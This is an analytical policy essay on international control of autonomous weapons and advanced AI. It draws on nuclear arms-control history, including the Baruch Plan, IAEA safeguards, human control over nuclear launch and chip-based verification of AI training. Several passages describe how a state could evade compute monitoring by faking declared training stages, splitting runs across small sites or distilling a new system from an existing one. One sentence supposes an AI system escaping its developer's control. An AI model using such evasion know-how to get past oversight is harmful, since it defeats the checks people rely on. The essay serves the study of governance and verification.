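Under the final mandate, the group will work by consensus to draft an instrument that sets out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states can carry it out. It will consider whether the law needs codifying or developing, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The group will meet in 2027 on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September, then for ten more days in 2028, and report to the 2028 meeting of the parties.

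The group can now write the instrument itself and not just its elements, which is a small advance. Ziegler reports that Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called it a significant step forward. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The group needs consensus to recommend a protocol, so the United States or Russia can still block one in 2028.

### Familiar methods

A delegate from the NPT or the Conference on Disarmament would recognise most of this. The last word settled that night, "elaborate", was already agreed language. The United Nations (2022) records that in 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", so every government had already accepted the word without starting treaty negotiations. "Without prejudging its nature" came from the 2023 mandate. The conference avoided ending with nothing because governments could repeat agreed language under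 which they had disagreed for five years.

Consensus and expert groups are common across the UN, not specific to nuclear diplomacy. The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons has a clearer nuclear link. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who organised the 2014 Vienna conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, organised another in Vienna in April 2024 on autonomous weapons. In both campaigns, governments and activists collected evidence outside the deadlocked forum, published lists of supportive states and used General Assembly votes to show how isolated their opponents were. Before the expert group's last session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties that were ready to negotiate.

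Campaigners also have a non-nuclear precedent. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used in war. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the protocol that bans them. It was an easier case because armies had other ways to do what the lasers would have done.

Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty must now leave the CCW, as states left the established disarmament forum to adopt the nuclear ban in 2017. Russia told the preparatory meeting that going elsewhere would be counterproductive. Japan has made a more persuasive case for staying. In 2024 its government argued that rules would work only if states with advanced technology took part, and 日本時事新聞 points out that Russia, North Korea and China did not support the October resolution. A treaty without those three neighbours would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs.

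A treaty on autonomous weapons would mostly regulate how armies fight, and Ebo and Prizeman suggest that broad support may be enough for such rules. Even an army outside the treaty might change its methods if its allies refused to join operations that violated the treaty. Such pressure would probably affect the United States, which fights alongside allies, more than North Korea.

### Nothing to count, nothing to test

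Arms controllers could count nuclear missiles because missile silos are large and do not move. But an autonomous drone can look exactly like one that a pilot flies by radio. The difference may be a line of software or a setting that a technician can change after an inspection. An army would have to reveal some of its most sensitive secrets to let an inspector read the code, and the inspector would still not know whether the army would use the same code in wartime.

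Observing the weapon in use is not much easier. If a drone hits a lorry 30 kilometres behind the front, the wreckage may show that it carried a camera and a processor, but not whether a person chose that lorry. The army that launched the drone has the only record. A treaty could require armies to keep such records and show them to investigators after a suspicious attack. That would resemble nuclear safeguards accounting and have the same weakness, because inspectors start from what the state has written down.

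The laser ban has no inspections either and has held up reasonably well, so verification is not always necessary. Verification matters more when cheating would bring a large advantage. That is more likely with autonomous weapons, because a drone that can find its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio.

The CCW group has also never done the kind of technical work that the Group of Scientific Experts did for twenty years. Its members spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, working on the wording of a text. The UN estimates that ten days of meetings cost $348,700. The United States spent about 86 times as much each year on the seismologists' data centre in Virginia. The CCW's annual meeting of parties in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

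Governments could begin testing without sharing secret weapons. They could run a published image recognition program on an agreed set of pictures and measure how its mistakes increase in fog, or in a region its designers had not prepared it for. They could also give officers from several armies a simulated targeting system that is wrong one time in twenty, and count how often the officers notice the errors when they have ten seconds to decide and when they have two minutes. The second experiment would give delegates some evidence on automation bias, which states should guard against under the agreed text, although it doesn't specify how. Both experiments would help delegates write better rules, though they wouldn't show whether a country obeys them.

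### Three lessons from 2019

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2019) drew three lessons from nuclear history in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*. He argued that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once they are built into institutions, that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control, and that military AI will remain prone to accidents that a promise of meaningful human control will not prevent.

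His lesson about norms has had little chance to work, because states have not agreed on the norm. Meanwhile, the technology has spread. Russia and Ukraine have both fitted drones with software that guides them to a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Many of these drones may fall outside the September 2026 description, since a pilot picks the target first, but they would need little extra software to pick one themselves. The nuclear comparison was always weak here, because enriching uranium is slow and expensive, which held countries back whatever they thought of the norm.

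Experts have been better at putting autonomous weapons on the agenda than at persuading the main military powers. Thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter in 2015 calling for a ban on weapons beyond meaningful human control. But they had no shared method of checking compliance with a ban, and none has yet had the access to a leader that Velikhov had to Gorbachev. Maas was right that experts need to organise, but these researchers organised mainly as campaigners. In Haas's terms, they shared values and a policy aim more than a body of tested knowledge.

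The warning about accidents has lasted best. Maas relied on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct a mistake. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The batteries' human crews had seconds to decide and trusted a computer that had misidentified the aircraft. Delegates in Geneva seem to have accepted the warning, since their text covers automation bias and calls for users to understand a weapon's likely effects. But they dropped the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, which would have done the most to address the danger.

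Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, looked at a much wider range of weapons and asked why some limits had held. They concluded that limits depend on whether states want them and whether they are feasible. In deciding whether they want a limit, states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. Limits are more feasible when it is clear what is banned, states can check on one another, and only a few states need to agree. Scharre and Lamberth thought a ban on all military AI was unrealistic but narrower agreements might work. The table applies these conditions to autonomous weapons and to a ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons.

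| Condition | Autonomous weapons | Machines that launch nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | High, and rising as jamming improves | Low for most governments, whose leaders want to keep control |
| Sense of horror or danger | Strong in many states, but the US and Russia also see benefits for civilians | Very widespread |
| Clear line | Partly: the 2026 description leaves networks unclear | Clear for the order to launch, unclear for warning and advice |
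| Ability to check | Very poor | Very poor |
| States that must agree | Dozens, since many can build drones | Nine |

The outcome in Geneva is unsurprising by these criteria. Autonomous weapons do badly on almost all of them, and events since 2022 have mostly raised the weapons' military value. But the criteria do not explain why the United States was willing to vote for a resolution in 2023 and not in 2025, a period in which the government changed much more than the weapons did. Scharre and Lamberth's framework is better for identifying which agreements are difficult than for predicting when a government will try to reach one.

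They also suggested ways to make AI limits easier to check, such as regulating a system's visible features or behaviour. States could, for example, forbid uncrewed boats from coming within a certain distance of a warship. The other side could see a violation on radar without knowing anything about the software. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea worked much the same way, and it may be a more useful nuclear-age precedent for military AI than the treaties that counted missiles.

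### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

Narrower pledges on nuclear command have come mostly from the nuclear powers. In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the NPT review conference that they would maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The American nuclear strategy published that October contained a similar promise. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, publicly asked China and Russia to make the same commitment.

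In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time the two governments had said so together. China had suspended their official arms control talks four months earlier, which suggests that leaders can agree on a short statement even without formal talks. Russia has not joined the statement.

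The Lima sentence is narrower than the 2022 text because it covers only the decision, not the actions that inform it. A false alarm on 26 September 1983 shows why this matters. A Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and judged that nobody would start a war with five missiles, so he reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket engines. If a program had done Petrov's job and passed the warning straight to the leadership, a human would still have made the final decision, and both countries could truthfully have called this human control.

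AI could make false alarms of a nuclear attack rarer but each one more dangerous, because so much depends on whether the person in Petrov's position doubts the alarm. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years, and that the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million. Over a million days it would produce about 100 false alarms and one real one, so an alarm would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about ten in eleven alarms would still be false, but officers would see an alarm only about every 249 years on average. They would have good reason to trust the system and no practice in doubting it.

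States without nuclear weapons have tried to move the subject into UN forums. In November 2025 the First Committee adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had promised three years earlier to avoid the danger it addressed. A government may accept a restriction it has written for itself and still not want the General Assembly to supervise it, especially when many of the resolution's supporters also want to abolish its arsenal. The gap between these 115 votes and the 163 for talks on autonomous weapons suggests that many American allies were unwilling to vote against the nuclear powers on this subject, or at least preferred to abstain.

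The 2026 NPT review conference was a chance to get all five recognised nuclear powers to agree on a sentence about AI. But it collapsed over Iran, and the parties adopted no text on AI. Delegates in 2031 will therefore have no agreed NPT language on AI to start from. By then, several nuclear powers that are now modernising their command systems will have made many of the design decisions.

### A promise nobody can check

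No outsider can confirm that a country keeps people in control of its nuclear weapons. Governments protect their command systems more closely than almost anything else, because an enemy who understood them might be able to disable them. A visitor who saw an officer at a desk could not tell whether the officer had enough time and information to disagree with the computer. Other governments can read published doctrine, watch exercises and recruit spies. They may learn something about a country's habits this way, but not what its software would do during an attack.

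Nuclear diplomats have made promises that could not be verified before. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could check that the other had done so, and crews could restore the targets within minutes. The agreement was a friendly gesture that probably did no harm, but it barely changed how quickly either country could attack the other. The 1972 convention against biological weapons is a more worrying example, because it had no inspections and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for most of the next twenty years.

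Governments have less to gain from breaking a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons than from breaking the biological weapons convention. Leaders rarely want to give up the power to decide on nuclear war, and generals do not want a computer fault to start one. The pledge is most doubtful where a government fears that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. This fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. If the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it could pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet Union kept people in the system. North Korea adopted a law in 2022 under which its forces would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack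 endangered its nuclear command. That may refer to standing orders for officers rather than a machine, but nobody outside the country can be sure.

So a pledge is most believable from the governments that needed it least, though it can still be useful inside them. In December 2024 the US Congress wrote into law that AI should not weaken the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. An engineer or officer who objects to a new design can now point to that law. The pledge may also help rivals learn from each other, as the Americans hoped when they talked openly about the electronic locks on their warheads. But the rivals would have to discuss what human control involves in practice, such as who may cancel an alarm and how many independent sensors must agree before the alarm reaches the president.

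Officials could exchange this kind of information without revealing how to disable a system. They could start with old false alarms, which are embarrassing but no longer very secret, and explain what each country changed afterwards. If the United States and then China described how a crew would handle Petrov's five-missile warning today, neither could verify the other's account. But specialists could look for gaps in the answers and ask about them at the next meeting, which they can hardly do with a one-sentence pledge.

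## Could nuclear-style verification and institutions work for advanced AI?

A pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons does not limit AI itself. Some researchers want governments to agree on limits for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, which companies train for months on thousands of specialised chips. A treaty might require developers to test each new system for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to stop building stronger ones for a few years. Governments would have to check that their rivals complied, and many proposals for such checks borrow from nuclear history. The boldest draw on the United States' 1946 offer to hand its bombs to an international authority.

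### The offer of 1946

The American plan began as a report that a panel of consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote for the State Department in March 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call it the most detailed American proposal of the period. The consultants did not think inspections would be enough, so they wanted an Atomic Development Authority under the UN to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that nobody would start far ahead if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. The United States would hand over its own factories and bombs in stages. Other countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the experts believed would not work in a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe point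 out that no such fuel was possible.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. According to the US energy department's history, OSTI's *International control*, his one major change was to insist on penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The consultants had left out punishments so as not to suggest distrust of Moscow. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch also left mining and refining to private companies and made a survey of Soviet uranium the first step.

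On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Soviet opposition in the Security Council then stopped it (Williams 2005).

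### Why it failed

Each government wanted the other to give up its main advantage first. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium deposits. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. The United States would keep its bombs until the last stage and could make more in the meantime.

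Any staged plan has this difficulty, because each stage helps one side more than the other. Inspection made it worse, because inspections thorough enough to convince Washington that there was no secret Soviet project would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe draw here on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that reassures one side can endanger the other.

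Neither the Soviet nor the American leadership wanted a deal very much. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. In Washington, many officials saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army and expected to have it to themselves for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and precision industry, but it tested a bomb in August 1949.

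The Americans also negotiated badly. Baruch made the veto his main issue and told the public the issue was vital, which made it hard for him to back down. Wallace and others pointed out that the veto barely mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to go to war whatever the Security Council decided.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. They can imagine agreement only in a very different world, for instance one in which Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had equal forces. Because this is a single case, they focus more on how people behaved than on the outcome. Officials who would normally have dismissed such a scheme took it seriously for some months, but much of their support was shallow, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

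Later writers have drawn different lessons for AI from this failure. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, blames governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty and recommends making it politically easier for them to do so. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, contrast the plan with the NPT, which they think became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They expect no similar AI treaty until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

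The historical record supports the partial approach, since the world created the IAEA in 1957 and the NPT in 1968 but never created the authority. But those partial measures took 22 years, during which the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years could agree with the whole diagnosis and still think partial measures would take too long.

A rejected offer can also turn into an ultimatum. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Today's proposals to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project carry a similar danger, especially if a government first makes an offer it expects the rival to refuse.

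### What would an IAEA for AI do?

Most current proposals are closer to the IAEA than to Baruch's authority. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one by the researcher Haydn Belfield, which would combine an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA with a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. But the IAEA does several different jobs, and some would be much easier to copy than others.

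| What the IAEA does | Nearest AI counterpart in 2026 | Would the job carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on warnings of accidents | EU rules on reporting serious incidents | Yes, with a treaty and no new technology |
| Writes safety standards and sends review teams on invitation | Government institutes that test some systems | Yes, but the standards would need frequent revision |
| Runs laboratories that analyse samples | Joint tests by several institutes | Partly: no agreed unit of danger exists |
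| Helps countries use the technology | Training courses and shared computing centres | Partly: countries can buy most AI services anyway |
| Accounts for material and inspects plants | None | Only if inspectors find something to count |
| Reports breaches to the Security Council | None | Poorly: the US and China both hold vetoes |

Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on notifying one another of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. They could write a similar rule for an AI system that escapes its developer's control or breaks into another country's computers. That rule would be harder to enforce, because a company may be the only one that knows about an incident involving its system. After Chernobyl, workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout before Moscow announced the accident.

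Technical help is part of the bargain that persuaded many states to accept safeguards. An AI agency would have less to offer, because anyone with an internet connection can already buy most of AI's benefits. It could perhaps offer access to advanced chips, whose export the United States restricts.

The biggest mismatch is that the IAEA's compulsory safeguards apply to states that have renounced nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian plants they choose to. The agency has never limited their arsenals. An AI agency built the same way might stop other countries from copying the most dangerous systems, but it would not restrain the American and Chinese developers who build them. The treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles are a closer precedent for restraining those developers, and they used no international inspectors.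 If an AI agency reported the United States or China to the Security Council, the accused country could veto any response. Baruch was right that the veto was a problem, although abolishing it on paper would not have solved it.

### Chips and plutonium

Inspectors also need something physical to inspect. Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and compute (the processing power used to train and run them), and only compute is bulky. Ansari gives the usual case for regulating compute, which is that training takes large buildings and a lot of electricity, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and engineers can count the calculations. The obvious comparison is with fissile material, and in some ways chips are easier to regulate.

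| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting it | Gives off radiation, and enrichment plants shed telltale particles | Large data centres give off heat and draw power, but neither reveals what the chips are calculating |
| Supply chain | Many countries have uranium; enriching it is the hard step | A few companies make the best chips, on machines that come almost entirely from one Dutch firm, ASML |
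| Existing stock | Plutonium lasts for thousands of years | Companies have already sold millions of chips, but newer ones soon outclass them |
| Copying the product | Every bomb needs its own material | A copy of a trained system costs almost nothing |

Rapid growth makes it less of a problem if a register leaves out chips that already exist. Suppose the world's total AI computing power doubles every six months. After two years it would be 16 times as large, and the original chips would provide only about 6 per cent of it. A register that recorded only new chips would therefore cover the other 94 per cent. But the unrecorded chips would still have as much computing power as the whole world had when the register began, and better algorithms would by then let them do more.

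The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is weakest on copying. A country that steals a bomb design still needs about 8 kg of plutonium for each bomb, whereas one that steals a trained AI system can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. Limits on compute can therefore slow the development of new systems but do little about existing ones.

The problem of detecting secret AI training is only partly solved. Ansari reports that in cooperative data centres, programs that analyse power use and network traffic have recognised AI training correctly 95 per cent of the time. Suppose a country declares 1,000 large computing jobs as weather forecasting or other ordinary work, and ten of them are secretly AI training. If a program classifies 95 per cent of both the secret and the honest jobs correctly, it will flag nine or ten of the secret jobs and about 50 of the honest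 ones, so about five flags in six will be false. Inspectors would face much the same problem as the seismologists of 1958. Nobody has properly tested the programs against attempts to disguise AI training.

### Baker's argument

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asked whether the obstacles to verifying an AI treaty would be worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. Baker did most of the research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy team. He found that the strongest verification systems for non-proliferation, for American and Russian missiles, and for nuclear tests had no known major failures, though weaker predecessors had missed a good deal.

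Baker then imagined a treaty on large-scale AI training that states would check through devices built into the chips, such as a log that shows any attempt to alter it. Judging by nuclear talks, governments would object mainly to the loss of secrecy, the cost and the lack of legal precedents. For each objection, Baker looked for a nuclear agreement that had faced it in an equal or worse form and still worked. Data centre owners may not want to disclose locations, for example, but Washington and Moscow told each other where their missile bases were. As for precedent, the IAEA began with research reactors and covered whole countries only decades later, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

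Baker's conclusion of "qualified optimism" depends on two conditions. Engineers must develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what companies do with them. States must also set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they can extend when a crisis makes them willing to do so.

The argument is useful because it turns a vague worry into a list of specific ones, but it has gaps. It shows that states have overcome each obstacle somewhere, whereas an AI treaty would have to overcome all of them at once. Baker also concedes that nuclear history offers no real precedent for checking software, which is what an AI inspector would most need to do. Nuclear inspectors also relied on outside help. Baker's appendix shows that the IAEA investigated secret sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly because foreign intelligence agencies had told it where to look. To detect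 an AI violation, those agencies would instead have to find out what happened inside a building that everyone already knew about.

The most valuable part of Baker's account may be its explanation of how the early safeguards went wrong. Negotiators around 1970 apparently assumed that intelligence agencies would report any secret plant and that few countries could build one. After Iraq proved them wrong, the IAEA could quickly adopt changes that needed only a majority vote, but the Additional Protocol needed each state's consent. AI will change faster than uranium enrichment did, so an AI agreement should let a technical body update verification methods by vote.

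### Six ways to check

Two years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) described in more detail what verification would involve in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They interviewed 18 experts and considered only AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They divided the task much as the IAEA did after Iraq. Inspectors must confirm that a country's declared AI work matches its description and follows the rules, and that nobody is doing undeclared work, either on spare capacity in known data centres or in hidden ones.

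Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle be enough on its own. One is security features inside the chips. Two more use separate equipment in the data centre: taps that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage.

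Verification at the sensor layer might begin with a developer declaring a training run and keeping a record of its stages. Inspectors would pick stages at random and repeat them on a small group of computers that both sides trust, to see whether they get the same results. If the developer had faked 5 per cent of the stages, repeating 50 would expose at least one fake about 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). The inspectors would then add up all the declared work and compare it with what the data centre's power use suggests its chips could have done.

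This last step is similar to nuclear accounting and has the same weakness. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 5 per cent error in the estimate would leave room for 5,000 chips to be used for something else, enough to fall within the scope of the rules. The other step has different problems. A cheat could design data that passes a partial repeat, and identical calculations on AI chips do not always give identical results.

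Six layers would be much safer than one if they failed independently. If each had an even chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. But only the three layers that rely on people are close to ready, and under the same assumptions they would miss one violation in eight. That estimate is optimistic because those three layers may fail together, since a government that frightens one engineer into silence has probably frightened the others.

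The technical layers still need a lot of work. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, were the least mature. Ansari cites one estimate that such devices would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Baker and colleagues see a use for the devices even without a treaty, since a seller who could verify how foreign buyers used the chips might not need to ban sales to whole countries. They also warn that the equipment could leak secrets or concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any step that shuts chips down.

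### How long would a limit last?

A limit that inspectors can check on the first day may become harder to enforce each month. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows why, using an economic model of two countries that agree to stop developing stronger AI.

In Gan's scenario, one country starts six months ahead. If it paused alone, the other would need 12 months to catch up rather than six, because about four-fifths of the follower's progress at first comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. If both pause, each keeps adding chips to serve its customers, and its computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of computing power, so each country's capacity for research doubles every year during the pause.

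A follower that secretly restarts on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits 24 months, it has 16 times the computing power and four times the research capacity, and needs only 5.74 months. The leader has to discover the cheating and respond within that time. As the time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. With Gan's numbers, this happens when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months.

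| Version of the example | The pause remains worth keeping until |
|---|---|
| Basic version | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries also do safety research and verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

The direction of the effect is easier to believe than the dates, whose decimals suggest far more precision than anyone has. Gan assumed what the agreement is worth to each country, and took several other inputs, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the danger of letting a rival look inside, which did so much harm in 1946. Including that danger would probably shorten all these times.

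If Gan is roughly right, governments can't agree on a pause first and develop the monitoring equipment during it. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in meters would take five and a half to eight years to become common, while even the most favourable version of the pause lasts less than three. The AI Futures Project's own plan includes a five-year pause. A treaty could make the pause last longer by also limiting the production of new chips, much as a ban on producing fissile material would limit new bombs. The country with fewer chips would then have the same reason to refuse as Pakistan, which opposes such a ban because it would lock in India's larger stockpile of fissile material.

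### Companies, code and doubt

Private ownership of AI is one of the critics' main objections, and Fujimoto and Benz add that competing companies may give too little weight to national interests. But the IAEA has inspected private nuclear companies for decades, and Baker quotes its 1998 statement that nobody had ever substantiated a complaint about leaked safeguards information. Companies in countries without nuclear weapons also feared that inspections would put them at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers eased this fear by offering to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants. The United States and China could similarly open some of their data centres before asking others to do so. The nuclear precedent is only partly convincing, because an enrichment company sells fuel and can keep its centrifuge design hidden, while an AI company's trained system is both its product and its secret.

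Speed is a more serious problem for any fixed threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call for a worldwide means of halting large training runs, but accept that better algorithms will make any compute threshold obsolete. If algorithms improved enough to halve the necessary compute each year, a system that needed 8 × 10^25 calculations today would no longer exceed the EU's threshold in three years. They suggest that an expert panel lower the limit whenever tests show that developers can get the same performance from less compute. That could work technically, but each revision would give governments a chance to renegotiate the agreement, and a panel that needed consensus might never lower the limit.

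A country has more ways to cheat with software than with centrifuges. It could split a training run among many small sites, or train a new system on the answers of an existing one. Ansari replies that equipment does not have to be impossible to fool. Signs of tampering on a chip would alert inspectors, just as a broken IAEA seal does. This helps with registered chips, but much less with unregistered ones.

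Governments also disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify nuclear-style verification and institutions. Baker and colleagues expect that a disaster or a near miss could change minds quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did. Perhaps it could, but agreement about the risk, while probably necessary for a treaty, is clearly not sufficient. In 1946, soon after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, hardly anyone disputed the danger of nuclear weapons, yet the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how to control them because each feared the other more than it feared the bomb.

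### Who could find things out together?

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in a yearly report. The dialogue lets all governments discuss the panel's findings. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI. The United States voted against the list of panel members in February 2026.

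The panel could greatly help a diplomat who covers AI one day a week and has nobody to ask. Governments that have read the same summary may at least argue about the same facts. But the panel reviews other people's research and has no laboratory, so if the evidence about a system belongs to the company that built it, the panel will not see that evidence unless the company publishes it.

Government AI institutes come closer to what the seismologists did, because they measure things. Ansari notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tests systems before their release, but only if the developers agree. Institutes from nine countries and the EU formed a network in November 2024. For its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same published model, Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method could change the results, which was useful to learn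 from a harmless exercise. China was not among the founders, so the network has mostly helped friendly countries learn about each other's methods.

AI researchers are a less promising expert community than the many appeals to them suggest. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory and make one of these appeals, give an example from the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors used a detector to tell them apart, because the missiles' warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, and any trained expert could repeat the measurement. No comparable test shows whether an AI system will behave dangerously, and methods for examining its inner workings have not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. AI researchers also disagree about what would cause a disaster.

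A smaller group of engineers could agree on a test if it worked on a narrower question, such as whether a power sensor or a data tap can be fooled. Even hostile experts can settle that by trying. American and Chinese engineers could build a small computing centre together, run published models on it, and take turns trying to hide a forbidden training run from each other. Neither side would expose a commercial or military secret, and both would learn how many chips can go missing before anyone notices. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and deliberate attempts to break the equipment, but they do not propose this exercise. It would resemble the warhead inspections that Britain and Norway rehearsed, but would improve on them by having the host try to cheat.

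The newest proposal is a "Manchester Compact" on AI. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's office announced that Andy Burnham would seek it in 2027 through Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so a promise to disclose incidents would reach the governments that matter most. But it has no permanent staff and its presidency changes every year, so it is poorly suited to preserving lessons from the disclosures. If Britain wants governments to keep learning much from them after 2027, it will need to have a body with laboratories and a longer mandate collect and compare them, and that body would have to include China's experts.
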